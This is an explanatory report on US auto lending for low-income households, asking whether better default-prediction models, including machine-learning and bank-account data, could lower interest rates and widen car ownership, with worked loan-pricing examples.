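# Predicting auto loan repayment: could better models lower interest rates and widen car ownership among low-income households?

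## How do low-income households pay for a car?

Borrowers repay an auto loan in instalments over several years, and the lender may take the car if the payments stop. Auto loans are the largest form of consumer debt in the United States after mortgages. Americans owed $1.7 trillion on them at the end of September 2026, about one-eleventh of all household debt, according to New York Fed figures reported by Derby (2026) in *NY Fed finds troubled debt levels ticked up in third quarter*. Poor households depend on auto loans more than most. Auto loans are the largest type of debt for roughly the 30% of households with the least wealth, according to the Chicago Fed's *The Importance of Cars and Car Loans* (2022), and vehicles make up most of what the poorest quarter own.

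Low-income buyers usually pay high interest rates on car loans, partly because many of them default. If lenders could predict more accurately who will repay, some of these buyers might get lower rates, which could help more of them own cars and find or keep jobs. Whether that could work depends a good deal on how people buy cars now, because several businesses influence the rate.

### One purchase

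Suppose a home care worker with $1,000 in savings wants to buy a $16,000 used sedan. Like most American buyers, she arranges her loan at the dealership. She fills in a credit application with her income, employer and rent, and lets the dealer pull her credit report, the record of past borrowing and repayment that credit bureaus keep on most adults. A formula turns that report into a credit score, which ranks people by how likely they are to repay. Her score is 570, which is low on a scale that usually runs from 300 to 850.

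The dealer sends the application to one or more lenders. Each decides whether to lend to the care worker and on what terms (underwriting). Some refuse, and the others send back a bid, which typically sets the most they will lend on that car, the longest term they will accept, the down payment they want and the interest rate at which they will fund the loan. She does not normally see these bids. The dealer chooses among them and need not choose the cheapest for her, since dealers can often add their own interest to the lender's rate (the dealer markup). The Congressional Research Service's *The Automobile Loan Market* (2026) points out that buyers who haggle hard over the price of the car may not know that the loan is negotiable too, and that many never ask for a second offer.

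Her $1,000 is the down payment. It reduces the sum she borrows and helps protect the lender against a loss if it has to sell the car, since a used car sold quickly rarely brings its sticker price. Lenders often don't have this protection. The Chicago Fed notes that auto loans typically exceed the value of the car on the day the buyer signs.

The contract then states the annual percentage rate, or APR, which is the yearly cost of the loan, including certain fees, as a share of the amount owed. The monthly payment follows from the loan amount L, the monthly rate r (the yearly rate divided by twelve) and the number of payments n:

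payment = L × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Taxes and fees aside, if she borrows $15,000 for five years at 19.1%, about the going rate for a used-car buyer with her score, she will pay $390 a month and about $8,400 in total interest. A buyer with good credit might get the same loan at 8.8% and pay $310 a month and $3,600 in total interest.

The buyer signs the contract with the dealer, who promptly sells it to the lender that made the chosen bid. She then pays that lender every month. If she fails to repay as agreed, she is in default. Some researchers count a loan as in default when it is 60 days late, others only when the lender takes the car, which is called repossession. The lender then sells the car, usually at auction. If the sale brings in less than she owes, she still owes the difference, which lenders call the deficiency.

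### Who does the lending

The care worker's loan was indirect, meaning that the dealer arranged it and a bank, credit union or finance company ended up holding it. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that 83% of auto loans are indirect. With a direct loan, the buyer gets approved by a bank or credit union before going to the dealership, so she already knows her rate and the dealer can't mark it up. But she has to find a lender willing to approve her, and banks and credit unions lend mostly to people with good credit scores. They make about half of all auto loans, direct and indirect combined. Finance companies owned by carmakers make about another fifth. Independent finance companies make less than a tenth, mostly to people with poor credit who are buying used cars, and they charge much more.

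Buyers whom all of these lenders turn away, or who expect to be turned away, often go to a buy-here-pay-here dealer, which sells the car, lends the money and collects the payments itself, so no outside lender competes for the loan. *Subprime Auto Lending* (Chyruk, Cox and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note, examines these dealers using credit records from 2018 to 2025. The average loan to a customer with poor credit was about $15,400, with a payment of $405 a month for 55 months, at interest rates far above those of ordinary auto lenders. About 14% of the balances these customers owed were on weekly or two-weekly schedules, compared with under 1% at other lenders, although the records showed a schedule for only a minority of loans. Frequent payments give the dealer steadier cash and an earlier sign that a customer is in trouble.

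These dealers' share of the market is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service puts it at roughly 10% of auto loans, while Chyruk and colleagues cite a national figure of 6%. In the staff note's data, they hold only 2% of money owed, but that count leaves out any dealer that lends through a separate finance arm. Their share is growing. In the same data, their balances more than tripled after 2018, while balances at other auto lenders rose by about a third. Some of the money they lend comes from large banks, which lend to these dealers against their cars and their customers' loans.

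### Scores, tiers and thin files

Lenders sort credit scores into tiers and call the lower ones subprime, but the range that counts as subprime varies. The credit bureau Experian uses 501 to 600 on a formula called VantageScore 4.0. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Borrower risk profiles* uses 580 to 619 on a rival formula, FICO Score 8. A score of 610 is therefore near prime on Experian's scale but subprime on the federal bureau's, and the same person may well have different scores under the two formulas. Applicants cannot always check which score a lender used because, as Consumer Reports warns, lenders have no duty to show it to them.

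Other applicants have hardly borrowed before, or have borrowed only from lenders who do not report to the credit bureaus. They have a thin file, a credit record with too little history to give a reliable score. Someone with a low score has usually missed payments or run up heavy debts, whereas someone with a thin file may be a good risk but lack the record to show it.

Credit records do not list income, so most data on loan prices is sorted by credit score, which is an imperfect guide to income. A cleaner who has paid every bill on time can have an excellent score. To compare borrowers by income, a 2026 analysis by the Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, assigned each borrower an income based on the county where they lived. It found that borrowers in the lowest fifth by income owed an average of $28,832 on their auto loans, nearly $4,000 more than those in the top fifth. This shows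 that people in poorer counties have bigger auto loans, but it does not show whether the same is true of poorer people within a county.

### What the loans cost in 2026

Lenders made $211 billion of new auto loans in the second quarter of 2026, according to the New York Fed's *Quarterly Report on Household Debt and Credit* (2026), and the median borrower's credit score fell seven points from the previous quarter. Total auto loan balances rose by $28 billion that quarter and by $21 billion in the next, to $1.734 trillion (EconoTimes, *U.S. Household Debt Sets $19.1 Trillion Record as Delinquencies Rise*, 2026).

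The average new-car loan in the second quarter was $43,610, with a payment of $765 a month at 6.35% interest. The average used-car loan was $27,852, with a payment of $542 a month at 11.19%. Both ran for a little under six years. These are Experian's figures, reported in CDG News' *Hybrid monthly payments are lower than other powertrains* (2026). New-car payments have since risen to $787 a month, and one new-car buyer in four was taking out a seven-year loan, according to Witman's *Car payments just hit a record $787 a month* (2026).

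New-car figures are a poor guide to what a low-income household faces. *State of the Automotive Finance Market* (Zabritski, 2026) reports that used cars account for 59% of vehicle financing and that nearly a third of used-car payments are still under $400 a month. The care worker's $390 payment is low for the market but not unusual.

Borrowers with lower credit scores pay much higher interest rates. The average rates below are for the second quarter of 2026 and come from Experian's *Auto Loan Rates and Financing for 2026*.

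| Credit tier (VantageScore 4.0) | New car: APR | New car: monthly payment | Used car: APR | Used car: monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super prime (781 or above) | 4.41% | $741 | 6.29% | $534 |
| Prime (661–780) | 6.15% | $770 | 8.81% | $528 |
| Near prime (601–660) | 9.71% | $816 | 13.93% | $555 |
| Subprime (501–600) | 13.52% | $805 | 19.10% | $567 |
| Deep subprime (300–500) | 16.11% | $779 | 21.62% | $570 |

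Used-car payments barely differ from tier to tier, even though the rate more than triples. Over 68 months, roughly the average used-car term, $534 a month at 6.29% repays a loan of about $30,500. In the bottom tier, $570 a month at 21.62% repays only about $22,200. People with bad credit therefore pay slightly more each month for a car that is worth thousands less and is presumably older and breaks down more.

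### Who goes without a car

More than 91% of American households have at least one vehicle, according to the Chicago Fed, and those without one are mostly poor. *The Necessity of Cars*, an article by three urban planners in Transfers Magazine, reports that just over 80% of households in poverty had a car in 2014, up from just under 60% in 1960. It also reports that 45% of the tenth of households with the lowest incomes had no car in 2013. The two groups are defined differently, since the poverty line accounts for family size and a ranking by income may not, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. Both of the article's estimates are also more than ten years old.

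Most low-income households already have a car. Those without one are few and tend to be very poor. Carless households in the poorest tenth made up less than 5% of all households in 2013 but 41% of those without a car. Some of the other carless households do not need one. Many people in New York City get by without driving, and the median income of its carless households was $36,600 in 2014, compared with $15,400 in Los Angeles. Counting households without cars therefore overstates how many a cheaper loan could help, although it also misses people who share one car between two jobs or drive one that may soon break down.

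### The argument as a chain

Laid out in order, the case for better prediction is:

better prediction → lower rates or more approvals → more cars → more work

A lender could use a better model to lower rates or to approve more applicants. Lower rates help people who would have gotten a loan anyway, while additional approvals help people whom lenders would have refused. The second group is more likely to be carless, and probably also more likely to default.

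Each link can fail independently. A household might get a car but see no change in employment, because the job was already on a bus route or because illness kept the person at home. It might also lose the car within a year and still owe money on it.

Lower rates might not enable many more households to buy cars. Cutting the care worker's rate by two percentage points would save her about $16 a month. That would help, but few people who cannot afford $390 a month can afford $374. Insurance, fuel and repairs would cost the same.

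Better prediction might not lower the interest rate for a borrower who has a credit score of 570 and pays 19%. A lender with a more accurate model may find that she is riskier than other people with the same score, and charge her more or turn her down. If it finds that she is safer, it may still charge her 19% unless a competitor has found this too. Even if the lender lowers its rate, the dealer may keep the saving.

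It may also not be possible to improve predictions enough to lower interest rates and widen car ownership. Lenders already score nearly everyone who applies. A better model would have to use additional information, available on the day of the application, to separate the borrowers who will make all 60 payments from those who will not. But repayment partly depends on later events, such as a layoff, a divorce or a transmission failure.

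## How do lenders predict who will repay, and how much have the models improved?

When the care worker applies, each lender uses a formula fitted to the records of past borrowers to estimate how likely she is to stop paying within the next five years. The lender has little more to go on than her credit report and application. These formulas work worst for people with credit scores as low as hers.

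### Building a model

Model builders must first decide what counts as default and over what period. General credit scores rank people by the chance that they will fall at least 90 days behind on any debt within two years. In *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, a study for the nonprofit research center FinRegLab, Zhao and Cochran (2025) followed newly opened accounts for only 12 months. They defined default as a 90-day delinquency, write-off, repossession, foreclosure or bankruptcy.

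A short window for observing defaults lets the modeler use recent loans, but it misses borrowers who default in the third year. Many subprime borrowers eventually default. *On the Convergence of Credit Risk in Current Consumer Automobile Loans* (2022) covers 58,118 auto loans that lenders had packaged into bonds. When the records ended, 37% of the subprime loans had defaulted and another 22% had no final outcome. The default rate was 52% for deep subprime loans and 4% for super prime loans.

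Lenders also have to choose the model's inputs. Most come from the credit report: late payments, balances, the age of each account and recent applications for credit. An auto lender can add facts that a general score leaves out, such as the applicant's income, time in their job, and the age and mileage of the car. It can also use the loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan divided by the car's value. A borrower who owes more than the car is worth cannot clear the debt by selling it. Buyers and dealers can overstate income, so some lenders check it against payroll records.

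The traditional way to combine the inputs is a scorecard based on logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, then converts the total z into a probability:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

probability of default = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z)

The x's are the inputs, and the b's are the weights that best fit the past loans. With invented weights, a very small scorecard might be:

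z = −2.2 + 0.8 × (late payments in the past two years) − 0.1 × (years in job) + 1.5 × (loan-to-value ratio − 1)

Suppose the care worker has two late payments and three years in her job, and borrows $15,000 against a car worth $16,000. Her z is about −0.99, which gives a 27% chance of default. If the dealer had overpriced the car and it was worth only $12,500, her chance of default would be 35%.

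A scorecard is easy to check and explain, but it is rigid. In this one, a late payment adds 0.8 whether the borrower has been in her job for ten years or ten days. Lenders partly get around this by writing separate scorecards for different groups. Zhao and Cochran's logistic model for credit-bureau data, for example, had five, and scored people with serious past delinquencies separately from those with clean files.

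Boosted trees find such combinations automatically. A decision tree sorts borrowers with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they paid late in the past six months and, if not, whether they have been in their job for two years. The first tree gives a rough prediction. A second tree predicts the first one's errors, a third predicts the errors that remain, and so on, and the model adds up all the predictions. Zhao and Cochran's models used between 456 and 8,539 trees. A neural network gets its flexibility by computing many weighted sums, applying a simple nonlinear function to each, and feeding the results into further sums. Logistic regression is the special case with no intermediate sums. Flexible models can also fit chance patterns in the data, so researchers test them on loans that weren't used to fit them.

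### Ranking borrowers and getting the level right

Researchers usually compare models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Here are two invented models' predictions for six borrowers:

| Borrower | Outcome | Model A: chance of default | Model B: chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Repaid | 10% | 2% |
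| Ben | Repaid | 20% | 4% |
| Carl | Defaulted | 30% | 12% |
| Dee | Repaid | 35% | 8% |
| Eli | Repaid | 45% | 14% |
| Fay | Defaulted | 60% | 20% |

There are eight ways to pair a defaulter with a repayer. Model A predicts a higher risk for the defaulter in six of them, so its AUC is 0.75. Model B does so in seven, so its AUC is 0.88. A gain of 0.01 in AUC means that a model ranks one more pair in every hundred correctly.

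Model B ranks people better, but its predictions add up to only 0.6 defaults, and two people defaulted. Model A's add up to exactly two, so it is better calibrated, meaning that its predicted default rates agree with the actual ones (although a real check would need thousands of loans). A good ranking is enough for a lender that only wants to refuse its riskiest applicants. To set an interest rate, the lender also needs to know whether a group's default rate is 10% or 33%.

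An overall error like model B's is easy to fix. Multiplying all of its predictions by a little over three would correct the average without changing how it ranks borrowers. It is harder to notice when a model is right on average but too pessimistic about one group, such as people with little credit history.

### Why low scores are hard to tell apart

A high AUC for the whole population can hide weak prediction among subprime borrowers, because many of the pairs are easy to rank. Almost any model can rank someone with a recent bankruptcy as riskier than someone who has never paid late. In Zhao and Cochran's data, the conventional credit score had an AUC of 0.87 overall, but only 0.73 among people with a recent serious delinquency, write-off or similar mark. About 10% of that group defaulted on their new account within a year, compared with under 1% of people with clean files. Lenders are therefore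 right to see the group as risky, but the score is less able to identify which of its members will default.

Two people can reach a credit score of 570 in different ways. One missed several payments while off work after surgery and is now back on full pay. The other runs out of money most months. Their credit reports may look much the same, because a report lists missed payments and their dates but not why they were missed or whether the person's income has recovered. The lender would like to give the first applicant a better rate, but usually has to treat the missed payments as a sign of persistent risk.

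A low score can also cause some of the defaults it predicts. *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, 2026) used a scoring rule that counts several credit applications within 14 days as one. People whose applications fall just outside that window lose about five points on average, with no other change to their credit reports. Among people with serious past delinquencies, the extra counted application raised default by 3.2 percentage points over two years. It had no effect on people with clean records. This evidence is about consumer credit generally, but it shows a problem with judging scores by AUC, which improves when people with low scores default, even if the low scores caused the defaults.

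### What machine learning gets out of the same records

Better methods can predict default more accurately from credit reports alone. In *Predicting Consumer Default*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2019) combined a neural network with boosted trees and fitted the model to Experian's records on a million American households. It predicted default better than logistic regression or a conventional credit score. For the fuller results in *Credit Scores* (2024), they fitted the model to one quarter's records and tested it on records from two years later, repeating this for outcomes from 2006 to 2016. The model used 79 inputs, all from credit reports, and predicted the same outcome that credit scores target.

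The credit score's AUC averaged about 0.85, and the model's about 0.91. The score's predictions also got worse after the 2007–2009 financial crisis, while the model's did not. The model gave more weight to the amounts people owed, which accounted for about half of the variation in its rankings, compared with 30% for the credit score. It gave the length of their credit history about half as much weight as the score did.

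To see what this meant for individuals, Albanesi and Vamossy sorted everyone into the usual credit tiers twice, first by credit score and then by the model's ranking, keeping each tier the same size. The model placed 47% of subprime borrowers (those scoring 500 to 600 in this study) in a different tier. The table shows where the model placed them and how many defaulted on some debt within two years.

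| Tier assigned by the model | Share of subprime borrowers | Share who defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Deep subprime | 15% | 92% |
| Subprime | 53% | 48% |
| Near prime | 22% | 17% |
| Prime | 10% | 8% |

This is probably the best evidence that better prediction could help people like the care worker. About a third of the people in her tier had a default rate less than half the tier's average of 44%, and the model could identify them from information already in their credit reports. Its predicted default rate was also within about one percentage point of the actual rate in each of the four rows.

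But the tiers have a fixed size, so when one person moves up, another moves down. The model would have put 38% of near-prime borrowers in the subprime tier, and 35% of the borrowers it moved down defaulted. These borrowers would presumably pay more if lenders priced by the model.

The gain for an auto lender would also be smaller than these figures suggest. Albanesi and Vamossy compared their model with a general credit score, but auto lenders already combine such a score with income and the loan-to-value ratio. They also included people who were 90 days behind on a debt when the model made its prediction, and 85% of such people are still that far behind three months later. Many of the subprime borrowers with a 92% default rate were probably in this group, and a lender could have identified them from their credit reports.

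The size of the advantage also seems to depend on the definition of default. Results in the 2019 paper imply an AUC of about 0.91 for the score and 0.93 for the model, a gap of only two or three points. About 34% of people were counted as defaulting in that version. The later one counted 18%, probably because it leaves out debts in collection.

Zhao and Cochran found a smaller gain among people who had just opened a new account, a situation closer to the one lenders face. With the same credit-bureau data, boosted trees raised the AUC from 0.865 to 0.883. The improvement was somewhat larger among people with recent serious delinquencies, from 0.729 to 0.758, but they remained much harder to rank than everyone else.

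They then simulated lenders with different limits on risk. A lender that refuses anyone with more than a 3% predicted chance of default would approve 67.7% of applicants with the new model, up from 65.2%. With a 7% limit, which Zhao and Cochran consider more typical of subprime lenders, the new model would mainly change who got approved. Approvals would stay at about 81%, but the share of eventual defaulters who got a loan would fall from 32% to 27%. Many subprime auto lenders accept default risks far above 7%, so the simulation may not describe them well.

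### Nobody knows how refused applicants would have done

Lenders learn whether someone repays only if they lend to that person. Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) finds it in medical testing, hiring and child welfare as well as credit. One hope is that better models will lead lenders to approve people they now refuse, but there are no repayment outcomes from those people with which to fit a model.

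Data on accepted applicants can also be misleading. A lender that approves a few people with very low scores may have a good reason each time, such as a large down payment or a relative who agreed to share the debt. If the data omit the reason, a model fitted to those loans will underestimate the risk of lending to other people with low scores.

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measured the problem with a rare kind of data, though on small online loans in Spain. The lender, Monedo, had approved 1,967 applicants at random, including people it would normally have turned away. Of these, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the borrowers it had chosen as usual. When the researchers tested a model only on the chosen borrowers, their estimate of its AUC was typically off by about 0.12, and such tests tend to be too optimistic. That error is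 twice the gap between Albanesi and Vamossy's model and the credit score.

Lenders have three main ways to deal with this. The cheapest is reject inference, which fills in guessed outcomes for refused applicants and fits the model to them too. Crude guesses make the model less accurate. When Kozodoi and colleagues treated every refused applicant as a defaulter, the AUC on the random sample fell from 0.80 to 0.67. Several standard methods made almost no difference, while their own method, which adds guesses for only a selected few, raised the AUC to 0.82. The guesses come from a model of accepted borrowers, so they contain little new information about anyone else.

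Guessing whether refused applicants would have repaid proved more useful for testing a model than for building one. Kozodoi and colleagues used existing scores to assign likely outcomes to these applicants, then averaged the results over many random draws. This cut the error in the estimated AUC from 0.12 to 0.01. A lender can do the same only if it keeps records of the people it refused, which raises privacy concerns.

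Approving some applicants at random lets a lender see whether they actually repay, but it is expensive. If two-thirds of a random group of car buyers defaulted, the lender would lose thousands of dollars on many of the loans, and many of the buyers would lose their cars. A lender could limit the experiment to applicants just below its cut-off, but would then learn little about those further below it.

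The last option is to look at how refused applicants did on other loans. Zhao and Cochran rely partly on this, since their data include people whom one lender refused and another approved. This method leaves out people whom every lender refused and those who borrowed from dealers that do not report to the credit bureaus. The other loan may also be a poor guide, because someone who can keep up with a $40 monthly credit card payment may not be able to manage $390 a month for a car.

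### Bank-account data

Bank records fill some of the gaps in a credit report by showing whether wages arrive regularly, how much money is left before payday and how often the account is overdrawn. In principle, a lender could use them to distinguish between the applicant who has recovered from surgery and the one who is short of money every month.

The measured gains from adding bank-account data are small so far. Zhao and Cochran matched credit records to bank-account data for 424,546 people who opened a credit account between April 2018 and March 2019. They turned the transactions into nearly 2,000 measures, such as the ratio of spending to income and the number of days since the last overdraft. Adding these to a boosted-tree model that already had full credit-bureau data raised the AUC from 0.883 to 0.885. Even among people with recent serious delinquencies, the AUC rose only from 0.758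 to 0.762. Switching from a logistic scorecard to boosted trees helped several times as much as adding the bank-account data.

Bank data may help more for people with thin files. Without credit records, it gave an AUC of 0.80, which is worse than a credit score but would be a great improvement for an applicant who has no score. Zhao and Cochran expect the largest gains among people with thin files but could not test this because their sample had only about 2,000 people without a score under the most widely used formulas, and about 3,000 who had a score but no more than two credit accounts. The sample also had relatively few people with low incomes or low scores.

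Evidence from small-business lending gives some support to the idea that bank-account data improves prediction most for borrowers with the weakest credit records. FinRegLab's *Sharpening the Focus* (2025) examined about 38,000 loans from online lenders. Bank-account data improved prediction for every group of borrowers, and FinRegLab reports especially large gains for owners with low credit scores whose firms were less than five years old.

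Companies that sell scores advertise much bigger improvements. In *Leading The Next Evolution In Credit With Cash Flow Insights* (2025), Experian promises "up to a 25% lift in predictive performance" and lists auto loans among the uses. In American Banker's *Experian releases new score with credit and cashflow data*, an Experian executive claims more than 40% for a newer score that also includes data on rent-to-own payments and small-dollar loans. These figures are hard to compare with an AUC, because the choice of measure can make a gain look larger. When Zhao and Cochran added bank data to a conventional score, the AUC rose by 0.7% at most, but another common measure of separation rose by 3.4%. The 25% figure may also apply only to the group of borrowers for whom the product works best.

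The evidence on rent and utility payments is even thinner. A record of paying rent on time should help someone who has never borrowed, though lenders can often see such payments in bank data already. Dalberg's *Smarter systems, higher stakes* (2026) describes "early gains in expanding access" from tools that use rent, utility and bank data, but warns that the strongest evidence often comes from the companies themselves. It cites the software firm Zest AI, which claims two to four times the accuracy of traditional models. That claim cannot refer to AUC, because a conventional score already reaches about 0.87 out of a maximum of 1.

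### Models trained on transaction histories

Some large banks now train a model on raw transactions, much as developers train language models on text, instead of relying on people to decide which features of a bank account matter. They then adapt the model to predict default. Nubank, a digital bank based in Brazil, converts each payment into a short series of codes for its size, direction and date, together with the words of its description. Its model first learns to predict what comes next in a customer's history, then learns to predict default from that history combined with the bank's usual inputs.

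Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025) report in *Your Spending Needs Attention* that this raised Nubank's AUC for credit default by 1.25% in relative terms, for example from 0.80 to 0.81. The gain came from better use of data the bank already had. Nubank uses the model for all its customers in one market, more than 100 million people. Ranking one more pair in a hundred correctly could be worth a lot of money to a lender of that size, but it would rarely change much for an individual borrower.

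Revolut, a British financial technology company, built a similar model from 24 billion events in the accounts of 26 million customers. *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) found that it outperformed the company's specialized models on several tasks, including credit scoring. The paper gives only relative improvements because the actual accuracy is commercially sensitive. Larger models may not improve predictions much on every task. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on business lending, points out that making Revolut's model a hundred times larger hardly improved its predictions of whether a subscription payment would recur.

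Banks like these have years of transactions for their own customers. A lender bidding on the care worker's loan has never dealt with her, so it would have to ask her, through the dealer, for access to her bank account. Applicants who agree may differ from those who refuse, and people who live mostly on cash have few transactions to share.

None of these studies reports a separate result for auto loans. Zhao and Cochran's sample includes them along with other new accounts, and Albanesi and Vamossy's outcome covers every kind of debt. An auto lender has information about the car that a credit card company lacks, and can use the car to recover some of its money, so the gains from better models could be larger or smaller for auto loans than in these studies.

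Some auto lenders already use the newer data. Lendbuzz, a Boston company that worked with 2,164 dealerships in mid-2025, combines credit-bureau records with bank transactions and details of the vehicle, according to Renaissance Capital's *Auto loan lending platform Lendbuzz files for an estimated $250 million IPO* (2025). It targets near-prime borrowers and people with no credit record. The rating agency KBRA describes them as people whom banks and carmakers' finance companies typically turn away even though they have enough verifiable income to afford the payments. This suggests there are safe borrowers for lenders to find, though lenders might identify many of them just by asking for pay stubs.

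## How far could better prediction lower the interest rate?

The interest rate on a car loan has to cover the lender's funding and operating costs, its losses from defaults, and some profit. Better prediction mainly reduces the losses. A lender that knew exactly who would repay would still have to pay its investors and staff, which limits how far prediction can lower the rate.

### The break-even rate

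The simplest case is a loan that falls due in a single payment after one year. Let c be the lender's funding and operating cost per dollar lent, p the probability of default, and R the share of the loan that the lender recovers after a default, mostly by selling the car. For each dollar lent, the lender gets back 1 + r if the borrower repays and R if she does not. It breaks even when

(1 − p)(1 + r) + pR = 1 + c

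which gives an interest rate of

r = (1 + c − pR) ÷ (1 − p) − 1

If c is 8% and R is 40%, a borrower who is certain to repay can borrow at 8%, while one with a 10% chance of default has to pay 15.6%. Near a 10% risk of default, each extra percentage point of risk adds about 0.84 points to the rate. The formula leaves out profit, but a lender can include a profit margin in c.

By this formula, the care worker's 19.1% rate would cover a default risk of about 14% a year. If the lender were certain she would repay and charged her only its costs, her rate would fall to 8% and her monthly payment from $390 to $304. Under these assumptions, better prediction could save her at most $86 a month, and no real model comes close to certainty.

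The rate also depends on how much the lender recovers after a default. If R were 60%, a borrower with a 15% risk of default would have to pay 16.5%, compared with 20.0% when R is 40%. A bigger down payment raises R, so it can lower the rate even if prediction doesn't improve. The timing of default matters too, because a borrower who stops paying in month 4 of a multi-year loan costs the lender far more than one who stops in month 40.

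The 8% is invented, but it seems about right. *On the Convergence of Credit Risk in Current Consumer Automobile Loans* estimates what lenders earned on used-car loans after expected default losses but before their own costs. It sorts loans by interest rate. "Subprime" loans have rates of 15% to 20% and averaged 17.97%, while "deep subprime" loans have higher rates and averaged 22.65%. In the early part of the loans, lenders earned about 7.5% a year on both groups, and about the same on near-prime and prime loans. Default losses therefore accounted for roughly 10 percentage points of the average subprime rate and 15 points of the average deep subprime rate.

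That estimate rests on assumptions about recoveries and covers only loans in four bonds issued in 2017 by CarMax, Ally and Santander, but it suggests that lenders were charging each group about the right rate on average. If so, a borrower could expect a much lower rate only if a lender could tell that she was safer than the rest of her group, or could keep future defaulters out of the group.

### Sorting borrowers does not lower the average rate

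Suppose 100 safe borrowers each have a 5% chance of default, and 100 risky ones each have a 15% chance. Each wants to borrow $10,000 for a year. A lender that cannot tell the two groups apart charges everyone the same rate, which economists call pooling. A lender with a better model charges each group its own break-even rate.

| Group | Chance of default | Rate when pooled | Rate when told apart |
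|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5% | 15.6% | 11.6% |
| Risky | 15% | 15.6% | 20.0% |
| Average | 10% | 15.6% | 15.8% |

The safe borrowers save four percentage points, and the risky ones pay about four and a half more. The average rate goes up slightly because the break-even rate rises faster at higher levels of risk. The lender collects $280,000 in interest either way, because the same 20 people default and the interest has to cover their losses.

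A lender with perfect foresight would instead refuse the 20 people who would default and charge the other 180 its costs of 8%. The interest bill would fall to $144,000. The $136,000 saving is what the defaulters had cost the lender, which lost $6,000 of each loan and the $800 it had spent on funding and operations. The average rate therefore falls substantially only if the lender makes fewer loans that go bad. The 20 people it refuses would not get a car, although some of them might have been worse off with one.

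Real models fall between these two cases. In the FinRegLab simulation of a subprime lender, about a sixth fewer eventual defaulters got loans under the better model. If the care worker's lender could cut its defaults by the same proportion, its borrowers' average default risk would fall from about 14% to 11.8% a year, and its break-even rate from 19.1% to 17.1%. She would pay about $16 less a month if the lender passed on all of the saving.

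She could gain much more if a model like Albanesi and Vamossy's moved her up a tier or two. At the average used-car rates for the second quarter of 2026, her payment would fall from $390 to $348 in the near-prime tier and to $310 in the prime tier. If the model moved her down to deep subprime, she would pay $411.

Even that understates the damage to the people who move down. The tier rates reflect who is in each tier today, and lenders would reset them once a new model changed the mix. Nearly all the subprime borrowers whom Albanesi and Vamossy's model moved down went on to default on some debt, so a lender that trusted the prediction would reject such borrowers rather than charge them 21.6%. The gains for people who move up are probably overstated too, because auto lenders already look at more than the credit score and may have given some of them a better rate.

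### When safe borrowers walk away

The calculations above assume that the same 200 people borrow whatever the rate. At 15.6%, some of the safe borrowers may keep their old car or borrow from a relative instead. If half the safe borrowers leave, 50 safe and 100 risky borrowers remain, the default rate rises to 11.7%, and the lender has to charge 17.0% to break even. That drives away more of the safe borrowers. If they all leave, the rate reaches 20.0%, the break-even rate for the risky group alone.

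This is adverse selection, the tendency of worse terms to leave a lender with riskier borrowers. Where it is strong, better prediction can lower the average rate by bringing safe borrowers back into the market. Adverse selection also puts pressure on lenders to adopt the better model. If a competitor can pick out the safe borrowers and offer them 12%, a lender that still charges everyone 15.6% will be left with the riskier ones.

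Lenders have other ways to separate borrowers. *Screening with Price and Data* (Li and Shimer, 2025) models a market in which lenders post terms, borrowers choose where to apply, and a lender then sees an imperfect signal of each applicant's risk. Under some conditions, borrowers sort themselves by the terms they choose, and lenders screen by price alone. Under others, safe and risky borrowers apply for the same terms, and the lender uses the signal to reject some of them. The market can also fail, so that nobody lends.

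More information may also change what lenders compete on. In *Collateral, Information and Welfare*, Dosis and Lashkarbolookie (2025) argue that banks facing better-informed financial technology companies respond with more attractive loans that require costly collateral, which can undo the benefit of the information. Their argument is about credit markets in general, and the effect may be weaker in auto lending because the car already serves as collateral.

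### Why data moves more money than it creates

Sorting borrowers clearly moves money from risky people to safe ones. In *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets*, Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2022) developed a way to measure whether sorting also makes people better off in total, and applied it to auto loans.

Pooling wastes money in two ways. Some safe people who would borrow at 11.6%, the cost of lending to them, do not borrow at 15.6%. Some risky people borrow at 15.6% even though the loan is worth less to them than the 20.0% it costs to provide. Charging each group its own rate corrects both mistakes. But these mistakes involve only people whose decision to borrow depends on the rate, while the transfer from safe to risky borrowers involves everyone who borrows.

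Suppose 1,000 safe borrowers would each take out a $10,000 loan at 11.6%, and each extra percentage point deters 20 of them. If pooling them with risky borrowers raises the rate to 15.6%, 920 still borrow, and each pays $400 a year too much. That $368,000 subsidizes the risky group. The other 80 go without a loan. Some barely wanted one at 11.6% and others would have paid almost 15.6%, so they lose about $200 each on average, or $16,000 in total, which is 1/23 of the subsidy.

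Now halve the overcharge to two points. The transfer falls by about half, to $192,000. The waste falls by three-quarters, to $4,000, because half as many people are put off and each of them loses half as much. In general:

money moved = price change × average amount borrowed

welfare lost = ½ × price change × change in amount borrowed

The amount people borrow changes with the price, so the loss grows with the square of the price change. When better data changes prices only slightly, it mostly redistributes money.

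Jansen and colleagues tested this using a rule that takes data away from lenders. American credit bureaus must remove the record of a bankruptcy, known as a flag, after seven or ten years, depending on the type of bankruptcy. The flag helps lenders predict repayment. In *Bad Credit, No Problem*, a study of the same rule, hidden flags were strongly correlated with later credit trouble among people who otherwise looked alike. When a flag disappears, lenders pool the person with people who never went bankrupt.

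The data came from a 10% sample of records from the credit bureau TransUnion for 2009 to 2018 and covered 865,499 people in the months around the removal of their flags. Their credit scores rose by 17 points. The interest rate they faced fell by 0.226 percentage points from an average of 9.02%, and they borrowed about 6% more for cars.

On a five-year loan, the monthly payment fell from 2.077% to 2.066% of the amount borrowed. New auto borrowing rose from $3,678 to about $3,892 a year per person, counting those who borrowed nothing. The gain was 41 cents a month per person, or about $24 over five years, and about $131 for those who took out a loan. Around 800,000 people lose a flag each year, so the total transfer was about $19 million a year.

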